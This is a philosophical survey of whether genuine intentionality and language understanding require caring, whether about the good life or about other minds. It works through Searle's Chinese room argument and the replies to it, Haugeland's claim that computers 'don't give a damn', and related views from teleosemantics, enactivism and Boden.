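# Whether concern for the good life and for other minds is required for genuine intentionality and understanding

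## What do intentionality, understanding and concern mean in this debate?

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about the weather has it, and so do hopes, memories, road signs and maps. Franz Brentano, who brought the notion into modern use in 1874, thought it distinguishes minds from everything merely physical, and philosophers have argued since then over how anything comes to have it. Some think it requires caring, so a being to which nothing matters could register signals from the world indefinitely without having a single thought about it. Others think nobody can have thoughts, or at least understand speech, without recognising that other beings have minds.

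Two widely held theories explain mental states without appealing to caring. Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role among inputs, other states and behaviour makes it the kind of state it is. Teleosemantics is the view that what a state is about depends on what natural selection, or a similar process, favoured it (or the mechanism that makes or uses it) for doing. The debate took its modern form in response to computers, through John Searle's Chinese room and John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn". Searle's 1980 thought experiment describes a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules but doesn't understand the language. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things.

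### Being about something, and getting it wrong

At dusk, Joan sees a small animal by the fence and comes to believe that there is a cat in the garden. Her belief is about the garden and what is in it, and philosophers use "intentionality" to mean just this property of being about something. The word has no special connection with intending. Pierre Jacob explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* that an intention is only one of the many states that have intentionality, along with beliefs, hopes and loves. Unlike kissing, which requires a real person, admiration can be directed at someone who does not exist, such as Sherlock Holmes.

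Suppose now that the animal Joan took for a cat was a small fox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) has a similar case, which shows what is wrong with the crudest causal theory of aboutness. On that theory, a mental representation R represents that an F is present if and only if every occurrence of R is caused by an F's presence. Since a fox caused Joan's belief, cats are not the only cause of beliefs of that type, and the theorist has to give them a wider content, such as "a cat or a small fox is present". That content is true, so the theory implies that Joan has made no mistake and, by the same reasoning, that nobody ever does.

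Most philosophers think this refutes the theory, because a state that could not misrepresent the garden would not be about the garden. Haugeland explains why in Haugeland and Pagondiotis's 2006 interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. He argues that if such states had no way to fail, it would be empty to call any of them a success.

Many arguments for concern start from the need to explain what makes Joan's belief a mistake and not just an event with an unusual cause. One candidate is that getting it right matters to somebody. Defenders of teleosemantics appeal to biological function instead. A damaged pineal gland may be unable to secrete melatonin and still have the function of secreting it, because past glands were selected for doing so. A belief-forming mechanism can fail in the same sense. Error is harder for functionalists to explain, at least if a causal role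 is just part of what a thing is actually disposed to do, because a broken part no longer has the disposition. Some functionalists avoid this problem by appealing to a state's normal role.

When Joan writes "cat in garden" on a note for her lodger, the ink marks are about a cat, but only because people who can already think about cats use them that way. This is derived intentionality. Original intentionality is aboutness that does not come from the aboutness of anything else. An example from Ellis, in *Intentionality*, shows that likeness alone is not enough for representation. Some natural markings on a slab of rock happen to match the layout of a town. It would be a stretch to say that the slab represents the town, since the match is a coincidence. But if somebody stencils the markings and gives the copy to a friend who is going there, the friend has a map.

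Writers who follow Searle often say "intrinsic" where Haugeland said "original", but the terms are not equivalent. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on language models, defines intrinsic intentionality as aboutness that is inherent in a system and does not depend on outside interpretation. On a teleosemantic view, a frog's perception of a fly has original intentionality because its content does not derive from anyone else. But the perception is about flies partly because of the history of the frog's ancestors, which is outside the frog. The same paper also describes intentionality as a relation between a subject and an object as presented to that subject, which may exclude many machines by definition. Daniel Dennett rejects the contrast between original and derived intentionality. He argues that evolution designed human beings much as human beings design programs, so the aboutness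 of a human mind is no more special than that of an artefact.

### Three senses of "understanding"

Joan corrects her note to "There is a fox in the garden", and the lodger reads it. If he knows English, he follows the sentence, in that he knows what would make it true and could translate it into French or answer a question about it. He may also understand that the fox is there because the neighbours leave their bins open, and so be able to work out that a lid would keep it away. And he may understand that the fox matters because Joan's hens are loose.

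This last sense is the hardest to pin down. Suppose the lodger can explain that foxes kill hens and that Joan will be miserable in the morning, but stays in his chair. He has plenty of information about what matters to Joan, but it is much less obvious whether he grasps why it matters or has merely learned that it does. It seems natural to require caring for grasping why something matters, but less natural to require it for understanding the sentence, which he plainly does. Anyone who argues from the first requirement to the second has to explain why the second follows.

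Writers on AI tend to draw a different distinction. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from a human-like kind that is embodied and experiential, and denies that language models have the human-like kind. This distinction applies within each of the lodger's three achievements. A system that reliably shut the hens in when a predator came near, and did the equivalent for sheep and toddlers, would have a fair amount of functional understanding of why the fox matters, whether or not it felt anything. Ellis supposes that most people would deny that Google Translate understands the languages it works with, but they could be denying any of several things.

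### Four grades of concern

"Concern" has at least as wide a range of meanings. In its weakest sense, it is only goal-directedness. A thermostat has this because it switches the heating on and off to reach and maintain a temperature, but nothing goes well or badly for the thermostat. If the room freezes, the people in it suffer. Even the thermostat's goal comes from whoever set the dial, much as ink marks get their aboutness from readers.

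A plant has a good of its own. Drought is bad for a geranium whether or not anyone wants it to live, and even though, as far as anyone knows, the geranium feels nothing. Enactivists, who think mind grows out of the way living things maintain themselves, have a similar but more exact notion. Slides from the research group IAS-Research (2010) define an autonomous system as a network of processes that enable one another under precarious conditions. Precariousness matters because a network that would run down without this mutual support has something to lose.

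The philosopher Bennett Helm explains caring by contrasting a chess computer with a dog that wants to go out. According to Vierkant's review of Helm's 2001 book *Emotional Reason*, the two differ in what Helm calls import. The computer pursues its goals rationally but does not care about what it does, whereas the dog values the fresh air. Helm ties import to patterns of emotions, which he regards as felt evaluations. To fear a dog, for example, is to feel the danger rather than merely judge that it exists. *Five Theses About Caring* agrees that animals can care but treats caring as a distinct state that cannot be analysed in terms of emotion, belief or desire. Both sides could accept a looser definition, on which a being cares if how things go matters to it, and this shows in feeling, in lasting commitment, or in both.

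The strongest grade of concern is concern for the good life, which means caring about what makes one's own life, or a life in general, go well as a whole. A woman who turns down a well-paid career because she does not want to have spent her life on it has this kind of concern. Helm thinks persons characteristically value things as part of the kind of life they find worth living. This concern does not require virtue or a correct view of what a good life contains, since people with shallow or even vicious ideas of the good life care about it too.

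In these examples, the higher grades come with the lower ones. The woman also cares about smaller things, has a good, and pursues goals. It is less clear that the higher grades require the lower ones, since somebody might build a machine that cared about things without having a living body to keep going. Another open question is whether a mind's parts must have concern, or only the whole. According to AI-Humanity's *Desire homuncularism*, a talk abstract, Dennett came to suspect late in his career that a genuine mind needs parts with their own simpler forms of caring and agency.

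### Minds other than one's own

Mindreading is working out what another being believes, wants or intends. The definitions that Overgaard and Michael (2015) collect from psychologists and philosophers in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research* also include sensations and emotions. A passenger who notices that the man opposite is annoyed has read his mind, and may soon forget that he was annoyed. Some researchers think we read minds by applying stored generalisations, such as that people who frown tend to be angry. Others think we imagine ourselves in the other person's place and see how we would feel. Neither method requires any interest in the other person's welfare.

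Having the concept of a mind arguably takes more than responding to other people's mental states. An animal might respond to an angry face, and even dodge the blow, with no idea that anger is a state someone is in or that this person could be mistaken. The usual test for children is the false-belief task. A child watches someone put a toy away, sees it moved while that person is out of the room, and has to predict where the person will look for it. Most children aged five and over pass. Overgaard and Michael use "mindreading" broadly enough to cover both abilities, but note that some theorists reserve it for the use of mental concepts.

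Concern for other minds, by contrast, exists when it matters to a being whether others have mental states and what those states are. This concern need not be kind. A con artist cares a great deal about what his victim believes, but he may not care at all how the victim's life turns out. A visitor at the bedside of an unresponsive patient may want to know whether the patient is aware of anything at all.

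### What a requirement can amount to

"Thinking requires concern" can therefore mean several claims, which differ in the grade of concern they require and in what that concern is supposed to make possible. It might be any aboutness at all, thought about an objective world, the use of language, or an understanding of value words such as "good" and "cruel". In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge treats a representation as objective when it concerns things beyond the individual's own proximal or idiosyncratic states. His test is perceptual constancy, as when an unevenly lit white wall looks the same colour throughout. Coliva (2012) reports in *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity* that Burge thinks many animals pass this test.

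The claims also differ in whether the condition is constitutive or only causal. In Coliva's account of Burge, constitutive conditions are those that make something what it is. Oxygen is only a causal condition of human thought. No human being thinks for long without it, but nobody supposes that breathing is part of what thinking is, and a being with a different chemistry might think without it. Concern might be connected with thought in the same way, because of how humans happened to evolve, but if it is constitutive, nobody could build a thinker without it.

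The same distinction appears in research on social life. In *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010) separate contextual, enabling and constitutive roles for interaction, and hold that interaction can sometimes replace mechanisms inside the individual. Overgaard and Michael grant that a child without intense social contact is unlikely to develop normal mindreading. But children pass the false-belief task by watching, without taking part, so mindreading in general cannot require interaction at the time, even if children need interaction to learn it.

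A thinker need not know about the constitutive conditions for thought. Burge holds that perceivers do not have to represent the conditions that make their perception possible. Similarly, it could turn out that only creatures with a good of their own can think, even though most of them don't know they have one.

Positions in the literature vary widely across these possibilities. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, holds that understanding is possible only with care and the capacity to take responsibility. Donald Davidson held that thought about an objective world depends on communication with another thinker. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) sets a much weaker condition, that meaningful speech requires intentions to refer or to communicate, which can be very slight. For example, a woman who picks up the name "Peano" from a web page implicitly defers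 to the page's author, and need not have any explicit beliefs about that person.

| Who holds it | What sort of concern | What needs it | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactivists | Having a good | Any aboutness | Constitutive |
| Dennett's late suggestion, in AI-Humanity | Simple caring in the parts | A genuine mind | Constitutive |
| Haugeland, in Haugeland and Pagondiotis | Caring, as commitment and responsibility | The distinctively human kind of original intentionality | Constitutive |
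| Lemelin | Caring, with responsibility | Understanding, including of language | Constitutive |
| Davidson | Recognising another thinker | Thought about an objective world | Constitutive |
| *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* | Intentions to refer or communicate, perhaps with no caring | Meaningful language | Constitutive |
| Some moral philosophers | Caring about the good | Value words | Constitutive |
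| Many psychologists, and Overgaard and Michael | Social contact in childhood | Normal mindreading | Causal |
| Functionalists and most defenders of teleosemantics | No caring | Any aboutness | None |

Four grades, four things they might make possible and two kinds of condition give thirty-two claims, before other minds are considered. Some of these claims entail others. If each grade requires the ones below it, anyone who thinks language needs a high grade must accept that it needs the lower ones too. Language also needs whatever all aboutness needs, because language is about things. The strongest of these claims is therefore that concern for the good life is constitutive of all aboutness, and adding concern for other minds makes it stronger still. A single speaker who understood sentences perfectly well but had stopped caring how life as a whole went would refute it. That speaker would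 not be evidence against the claim that language needs caring of some sort, or that aboutness needs a living body.

Few authors defend the strongest combination. Haugeland limits his claim about responsibility to a kind of original intentionality that, so far as anyone knows, only humans have. Helm similarly argues that being the sort of knowers we are depends on valuing objective truth together and holding one another responsible to it, but this too is a claim about persons. Both can accept that a dog takes the animal by the fence for a cat. A defender of the strongest combination would have to deny this or say that the dog has views about its life as a whole.

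## Does Searle's Chinese room argument make concern a condition of understanding?

John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that a machine could answer every question correctly and still understand nothing. Searle never presents it as an argument about caring, though it can be read that way because the man in the room has no interest in what his symbols are about. It offers less support than one might expect for the view that understanding requires concern.

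### The room and its target

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story doesn't tell them so. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the program was Schank and Robert Abelson's Script Applier Mechanism. Searle's target was "strong AI", the view that the program literally understands the story and that its workings explain how people understand it. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of such programs as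 tools for studying the mind.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which to him is meaningless squiggles. Rules in English tell him how to match symbols by their shapes and which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers. After some practice his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, in the ordinary way. The argument can be put in four steps:

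1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the program.
3. Searle does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's argument does not depend on how crude Schank's program was, and he told critics who were waiting for better programs that it would apply to those too. In *Scientific American* (1990), he extended it from understanding Chinese to perception, thinking and the rest of cognition.

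Searle also held that brain processes cause intentionality, and concluded that anything else capable of producing it must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He called this step trivial, but it is trivial only if "equal" means sufficient to produce intentionality. Read that way, the conclusion doesn't specify which of the brain's many powers produce intentionality, so someone could propose that the relevant one is the power to care.

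### The systems, robot and other-minds replies

Defenders of the systems reply deny the first premise. They say the man is only one part of a system that also contains the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The system would then be part of the man, so Searle concludes that it can't understand Chinese if the man doesn't.

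That inference is weak as it stands, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. Joan is not kidney-shaped, but her kidneys are. Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out in one of the 27 commentaries published with the paper that the man and the system would give different answers if asked whether they understand Chinese. The system, asked in Chinese, would reply that of course it does, while the man, asked in English, would say he doesn't. John McCarthy, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), compared the man to Mr Hyde carrying out in his head a process called Dr Jekyll. Hyde knows no Chinese, but McCarthy thought that Jekyll could understand it if the process met certain other conditions.

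Searle has better replies. The part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. The only reason to credit the Chinese part with understanding is that it gives good answers, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough. Searle adds that his stomach also has inputs and outputs, and someone could describe it as running a program, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

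These points put the burden of proof on the system's defender, but they don't show that the system lacks understanding. Two critics accused Searle of assuming that no other mind could run on his mind without his knowing it. He replied that he assumed no such thing and that, for all he knew, it was false. But if another mind could be there without his knowledge, his ignorance of Chinese cannot settle whether that mind understands Chinese.

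The robot reply puts the program inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are causally connected to the things they stand for. Searle thinks this already gives up strong AI, because it adds something to the program. He adds that he could sit inside the robot himself without knowing that some of his symbols came from the camera and others moved the legs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the right kind of causal link would be enough for meaning. Searle answered that a symbol's link with egg foo yung does nothing for the man in the room unless he becomes aware of it, and that awareness is already intentional.

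According to the other-minds reply, people can tell that someone understands Chinese only from behaviour, so they should judge computers by the same standard. For Searle, the issue is what people have when they understand, not how others find out. Behaviour may be good evidence of understanding without constituting it.

### What Searle thought was missing

Searle first says that he understands the English stories and not the Chinese ones because he knows what the English means. When pressed on what this knowledge consists in, he turns to biology. He regards intentionality as a product of the brain, much as digestion is a product of the gut, and admits that he doesn't know how the brain produces it. He thinks it is an empirical question whether silicon could do the same.

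In his response to the commentaries, Searle distinguished intrinsic intentionality, which belongs to actual mental states, from what he called observer-relative ascriptions. On this account, someone who says that a thermostat believes the room is cold is talking about how people use thermostats. The purposes involved are those of the people who built the thermostat.

Searle also tied intentionality to consciousness. As Grover Maxwell noted in his commentary, Searle wrote in 1979 that only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional ones, while admitting he could not demonstrate it. By the early 1990s he was defending a "connection principle", on which an unconscious state is intentional only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious. In 2010 he said the Chinese room had shown that a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia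 of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the 1980 argument does not directly support the claim about consciousness. It adds that a robot might have the consciousness and desires of a dog but no understanding of language.

Searle also argued, in his 1983 book *Intentionality*, that beliefs and desires have content only against a "Background" of capacities that do not themselves represent anything. For example, English speakers know that cutting grass and cutting a cake call for different tools, though "cut" has the same literal meaning in both. He counts walking, eating and grasping among these capacities. He lists eating as something people are able to do, so its inclusion does not show that he makes concern a condition of having content, even though creatures eat because they need to.

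In this argument, Searle does not name caring as the missing ingredient. He credits the English-speaking part of himself only with knowledge, such as knowing that the story is about a restaurant and that someone is asking him questions. His definition of intentionality covers beliefs, desires and intentions, but he does not make the beliefs depend on the desires. The definition excludes undirected anxiety, although a good deal seems to matter to an anxious person. He also grants intentionality to human infants, who can hardly have views about how a life should go.

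The man in Searle's room cares about his life just as much when he is handling Chinese as when he is reading English. He understands only the English, so whether he cares about anything cannot explain the difference. He doesn't care about the burnt hamburger in the Chinese story because he doesn't know there is one. At least here, it seems he would have to understand the story before he could care about what happens in it. It could still be true that a being that cared about nothing would never understand any language.

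### A rule book for caring

Suppose the programmers decide that the room lacks concern and write a second rule book to supply it. When a story mentions a sick child, the man must write a certain symbol in a ledger and raise the number beside it each day that passes without news. Once the number passes fifty, he must set other questions aside and hand out symbols that, unknown to him, ask how the child is. For weeks the people outside receive what read like letters from a worried friend, though the man has never heard of the child and may be bored.

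If Searle's original argument works, so does this one, and caring is not a matter of running a program either. Searle accepted something close to this. Wilensky had objected that a person in the room could also simulate undirected anxiety, and Searle agreed that he could have used pains, tickles or anxiety as his example, though these interested him less and AI researchers discussed them less. By his standards, then, a program for caring would only add more symbol manipulation to the room.

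The defender of concern can instead say that caring is not a program, but must then say what it is. If it is a kind of feeling, perhaps any sort of consciousness would be enough for understanding, and the defender needs a further argument that a conscious but indifferent being could not understand. If it depends on having a living body, the brain processes Searle appeals to are a rival candidate. Haugeland connects caring with responsibility. In Haugeland and Pagondiotis, he considers the suggestion that someone who disobeys a rule out of love or conscience is merely following a higher-priority rule, as a computer does when its operating system blocks another program. He calls the idea absurd, "and even vile". He clearly rejects this account of caring, but his disgust is not an argument that a program could never produce caring. Any of these proposals might be right, but the Chinese room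 argument gives no reason to prefer one over another.

Alternatively, the defender could borrow the systems reply and say that the system cares even though the man doesn't. This is plainly correct for the weakest grade of concern. Donald Walter pointed out in his commentary that neither the metal strip in a thermostat nor the furnace keeps a room's temperature within limits by itself, but together they do.

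The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that Lawrence Davis presented in 1974, in which an army of people with telephones runs a giant robot from offices inside it. Their calls reproduce whatever organisation a functionalist thinks pain consists in. Many people find it harder to believe that the robot could be in pain while its staff calmly worked than that a system might understand Chinese. Wilensky had the same reaction. He could easily accept a computer that knew things, found it a little harder to accept one that believed things, and balked at one that felt love, rage or pain.

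Still, the staff's calm is no better evidence that the robot lacks concern than the man's ignorance of Chinese is that the system lacks understanding. David Cole imagines that his neurons are conscious and that each finds it implausible that they could together produce someone who understands English. The neurons would be wrong, and they would be just as wrong to doubt that they could produce someone who worries. So the systems reply blocks the inference from part to whole equally well for understanding and for concern.

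Answering questions about a story is stronger evidence of understanding it than writing worried letters about a child is of worrying, because answering questions is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by understanding a story. Writing worried letters is a much smaller part of worrying, and a con artist can do it. The difference is smaller if caring is a lasting commitment rather than a feeling. A system that kept asking after the child for ten years, at the expense of its other tasks, would then have a better claim to care than one that wrote for a week.

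Understanding might also be possible without concern. Searle had remarked that nobody expects a simulated storm to leave them wet. Wilensky replied that a simulation preserves some properties and not others, so if understanding is essentially a logical or symbolic activity, a simulation of it will literally understand. If understanding is symbolic in this way but caring is physical, like digestion, the room would understand Chinese without caring about anything.

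Anyone who holds that understanding requires concern needs an argument other than Searle's, whether or not the systems reply succeeds. If the reply fails, the room lacks something that no program can supply, but Searle's argument does not identify it as concern. If the reply succeeds, Searle has not shown that the room fails to understand, so there is no failure for a lack of concern to explain.

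### Motives in the commentaries

In one of the 27 commentaries, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher made motives part of understanding. They agreed with Searle that no existing program understood anything, but thought this was because the programs lacked connections with a larger system. They argued that processing a sentence counts as understanding only if it can interact with such things as beliefs, motives and decisions. If the man in the room received a message in Chinese saying that his house was on fire, he would process it correctly but would not act on it, because the processing would not affect his beliefs or motives.

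Sloman and Croucher conjectured that motives are typically symbolic representations that control what a system attends to, which goals it sets and what it does. Some motives interact with beliefs to produce disturbances such as fear or shame. For a system's motives to be its own, they must have developed through feedback over a long series of experiences. Sloman and Croucher believed that a purely formal specification could eventually capture all this. They didn't think such a mind needed a body, although a mind that had never interacted with the world could not think about Paris.

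This goes well beyond a thermostat's goal-directedness, and it amounts to caring if playing the right causal role is enough for caring. Searle replied that he could run the larger program himself, however big it was, so his objection about following a rule book applies to caring too. The burning house is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a fluent reader of Chinese who hated the house might understand the message perfectly well and still stay where he was. Sloman and Croucher can accept this, since they require only that the message be able to engage his motives. But that makes their condition quite weak. It does not specify which motives he must have, let alone require him to care about his life as a whole. Five years later Sloman, in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, held that even computers without AI programs have a significant share of the characteristics of human understanding.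 He considered whether they "really" understand to be a question of definition, with an ethical question remaining.

In his own commentary, Schank unexpectedly conceded that his programs did not understand, in a sense of the word that involves "true empathy of feeling and expression". That demanding sense is closer to grasping why the fox matters to Joan than to following her note. Schank gave no argument that anyone needs such empathy to work out whether a man ate his hamburger.

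In his commentary, Haugeland challenged Searle's appeal to the causal powers of neurons. He imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a coating that stops them firing, and a demon who stimulates each neuron just as if its neighbours had fired. He argued that she would still understand Chinese, even though her neurons had lost the relevant powers and the demon knew only English. Searle called the argument genuinely original, but answered that her neurons still had the right powers and only needed help.

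Haugeland was still making a related point 26 years later, in Haugeland and Pagondiotis. He grants that Searle would not learn Chinese by following the rules, but says this is beside the point because nobody had suggested that the processor would understand. The hope was that a complex system containing the processor and the rules could understand. He thinks that hope failed for the symbol-processing programs of the time because they could not pick out which facts were relevant and their designers neglected perception and skill, not because a person could do the processor's job. Haugeland does believe that a system has to give a damn to understand, but he had to find other arguments for this.

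## Does understanding language require "giving a damn"?

Haugeland remarked that computers "don't give a damn" in *Understanding natural language* (1979), a year before Searle's paper on the Chinese room. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, Haugeland held that someone understands a text if it enables them to answer the questions it would enable competent people to answer. The computers of the 1970s usually failed this test, and Haugeland wanted to explain why.

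His explanation relies on holism, the idea that a reader can't make sense of a part, such as a word, without considering a larger whole. He distinguishes four kinds of holism by what that whole is. Only the last, which he calls existential holism, involves caring.

### Boxes, pens and raincoats

Haugeland calls the simplest kind the holism of intentional interpretation. If a man lies down in the middle of the road, he may be exhausted, he may be protesting against heavy lorries, or he may believe he is part of the road. Nobody can tell which without making assumptions about what else he believes and wants. Haugeland's own example is chess. Lemelin explains that to convince a sceptic that a strange machine plays chess, someone has to identify its inputs and outputs, supply a consistent way of translating the outputs into moves, and let the sceptic play against it. One output makes sense as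 a queen move only if earlier outputs were certain other moves. Computers could already handle this kind of holism in 1979, because the rules of chess fix in advance what can count as a move.

Common-sense holism gave them much more trouble. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine could translate "The box was in the pen" into a language with different words for a fountain pen and a playpen. A person knows that boxes are usually too big to fit inside fountain pens, and so takes "pen" to mean a playpen. A machine could store the sizes of these objects, but it would also store their colours, prices and uses, and nothing in the sentence indicates that size is the relevant fact. In Haugeland and Pagondiotis, Haugeland adds a sentence before it: "They never found the microfilm." Now the box may be tiny and the pen may be a fountain pen. The number of combinations of facts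 that might be relevant explodes, and each sentence of context increases it further.

Another of Haugeland's examples is "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could refer to either the raincoat or the bathtub. Some programmers hoped to list the facts relevant in each type of situation. Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI who had taught Haugeland, replied that a machine would then need further facts to recognise which situation it was in.

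Situation holism concerns whole episodes. In one of the essay's stories, Khoja looks down a well one evening and sees the moon in it. He thinks it won't help anyone down there, so he throws in a hook on a rope. The hook snags on a rock, he pulls until it breaks loose, and he falls on his back. From the ground he sees the moon in the sky where it belongs, and he is proud of his good work. The story never mentions a reflection, so to understand why Khoja is proud, the reader has to work out that he mistook a reflection for the moon and the rock's drag for the moon's weight, and then read the last sentence from his point of view. This takes a good deal of intelligence but doesn't obviously require any concern for Khoja.

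### The rat up the trouser leg

Haugeland introduces caring with a story about a friend who kept a white rat. It usually followed her around campus, but one day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She very sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded.

Most people find this funny, and Haugeland thinks that is mainly because she was embarrassed. In Lancaster University's account of his argument, someone translating the story into German must choose among several equivalents of "sheepish", which can suggest that a person is simple, stupid or bashful. The translator can choose correctly only by appreciating that the incident was embarrassing. But to be embarrassed, a being must have a sense of itself that matters to it and that events can awkwardly compromise. Haugeland concludes that the translator needs such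 a sense too.

Haugeland makes a similar point about guilt with a story. Ralph asks Lucifer how someone so brilliant and beautiful lost his place in heaven. Lucifer suggests a game in which he sits on a rock while Ralph keeps praising him. After some hours Ralph gets bored and proposes taking turns. "Ahh," Lucifer sighs, "that's all I said." The reader has to see that Lucifer is passing off a catastrophic betrayal as a small lapse of tact. Haugeland thinks we see it because we have felt guilty ourselves, on a smaller scale, and know the temptation to make the offence sound trivial.

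Haugeland denies that everyday talk differs in kind from such literary stories, which counts against the hope that a computer could understand everyday talk even if it couldn't understand literature. In a passage that Lemelin quotes, he writes that the most ordinary conversations, apart from those on a few narrow subjects such as chess or airline reservations, are "fraught with life and all its meanings". He concludes that only a being that cares who it is, as something that endures, can read.

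Feeling embarrassment certainly requires caring, but it is less clear that recognising someone else's embarrassment and the reason for it does. The translator needs only that recognition to pick the right German word. People often understand the motives of others whose concerns they don't share. A reader with no religion can see why a monk is distraught at having broken a vow, and someone who thinks family honour is nonsense can follow a story about a duel.

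One of Haugeland's own examples, a fable by Aesop, illustrates this. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer chases the snake with an axe and cuts off its tail, and the snake then nearly ruins the farm by biting the animals. When the farmer brings sweets and suggests they are now even, the snake tells him to take his gifts away, because he can never forget his son and it can never forget its tail. Readers understand the snake even though they have never lost a tail themselves.

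Haugeland could reply that they do so by drawing on losses of their own. That is plausible, but it requires much less of them than his conclusion does. They need to have cared about something, but not about tails or about who they are as enduring wholes. A four-year-old who has lost a toy rabbit, for example, can understand why the snake is still angry.

A reader might even understand the story without ever having been embarrassed. If she had read a thousand novels in which people are embarrassed, she might choose the right German word, predict that the friend would be telling the story with a laugh ten years later, and explain why the applause made things both better and worse. By Haugeland's own standard of answering questions, she would understand the story. She wouldn't know what the friend's embarrassment felt like, but it isn't obvious that knowing this is part of understanding the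 text.

The exceptions also weaken Haugeland's conclusion. If a system with no self could understand talk about airline reservations, then understanding language does not always require a self. At most, it requires one for the many conversations in which somebody's pride or guilt is at stake.

### What matters for its own sake

It is also not obvious why caring about anything should depend on caring about who one is. Haugeland answers that who one is "plausibly matters for its own sake". He seems to think that most things matter because they serve something else, and that this series has to end with something that matters for its own sake. Machines "at present" lack any personality, he adds, so nothing can really matter to them. But he claims only that a person's identity is at least one thing that matters for its own sake. A dog may enjoy a walk for its own sake without any view about what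 sort of dog it is, and something might conceivably matter in the same way to a machine with no personality.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, holds that caring depends on needs. In her view, people care about food, company and respect because they need them, whereas a computer needs nothing and its goals are really those of its users. But needs are not enough for caring, since a geranium needs water and doesn't care whether it gets any. People can also care about things they don't need. A woman may care whether a forest she will never visit is still there a century after her death. Boden could reply that nobody would come to care about distant forests without first having needed food and comfort. That may be true of humans, but as it stands, the reply makes needs only a causal condition of caring.

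Haugeland himself came to doubt that an argument from caring could show much. Two years after the essay, in *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) distinguished two ways of arguing against intelligent machines. A critic can say that a machine would understand nothing however well it behaved, because it lacked, say, consciousness or caring, just as a drink made from coal tar would not be wine whatever it tasted like. Or a critic can predict that machines will never behave that well, just as one might say that nobody can make coal tar taste like wine.

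Haugeland thought the prediction about behaviour much more likely to succeed. Arguing that machines can't care because they are cold calculators assumes what is in dispute. He wrote that if a robot seemed sympathetic, ambitious and embarrassed at the appropriate moments, and especially if its feelings were hurt by being called an unfeeling hunk of metal, it would be very difficult to maintain that description.

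The prediction has not held up for reading. Even Lemelin, who defends Haugeland, accepts that language models now appear to meet the challenges of the first three kinds of holism. Anyone who still thinks such systems understand nothing has to use the kind of argument Haugeland trusted less, and needs a better account of what caring contributes.

### Answering to the object

In *Authentic intentionality* (2002), a later work that he summarises in Haugeland and Pagondiotis, Haugeland starts from aboutness and asks how anyone can be right or wrong about things in a way that depends on the things themselves.

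Suppose two thermometers hang on the same wall, and one reads 18 degrees while the other reads 21. At least one is wrong, but the disagreement makes no difference to either thermometer. A scientist who saw the readings would want to know which instrument was faulty. On Haugeland's view, scientists' claims answer to how the world is because scientists react this way.

This can go as far as giving up a fundamental theory. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was rotating slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity allowed. Astronomers rechecked the observations and calculations, and some searched for an unknown planet near the Sun whose pull would explain the difference, but there was none. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity, and physicists eventually gave up Newton's as the fundamental account.

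McManus, in *Beholdenness to entities and the concept of 'Dasein'*, describes two forms of self-criticism that Haugeland finds in honest science. A scientist who gets a result that her theory rules out first checks for sloppy work, using her profession's rules for doing experiments properly. If the work was sound, she has to question the laws that made the result seem impossible. Haugeland's argument from this to caring has roughly the following steps:

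1. A claim is about an object only if it can be right or wrong, depending on how the object is.
2. An object can show that a claim is wrong only through some conflict, for example between theory and observation.
3. A conflict corrects nothing unless somebody refuses to put up with it and tries to resolve it.
4. Sometimes every repair fails, and the only responsible course is to give up the whole theory.
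5. So claims can be about objects only if some people care about such conflicts and are ready, at the limit, to give up their theories.

Defenders of teleosemantics would reject the third step, because natural selection can eliminate error-prone frogs even if nobody minds the errors. Haugeland can partly agree with them, since he limits his claim to distinctively human intentionality, which leaves room for a simpler kind in animals. A bird that has been stung by a wasp may avoid hoverflies, which look like wasps but are harmless. The bird misses some meals, and a biologist may call this a mistake, but the bird has no theory of wasps that it could feel obliged to give up.

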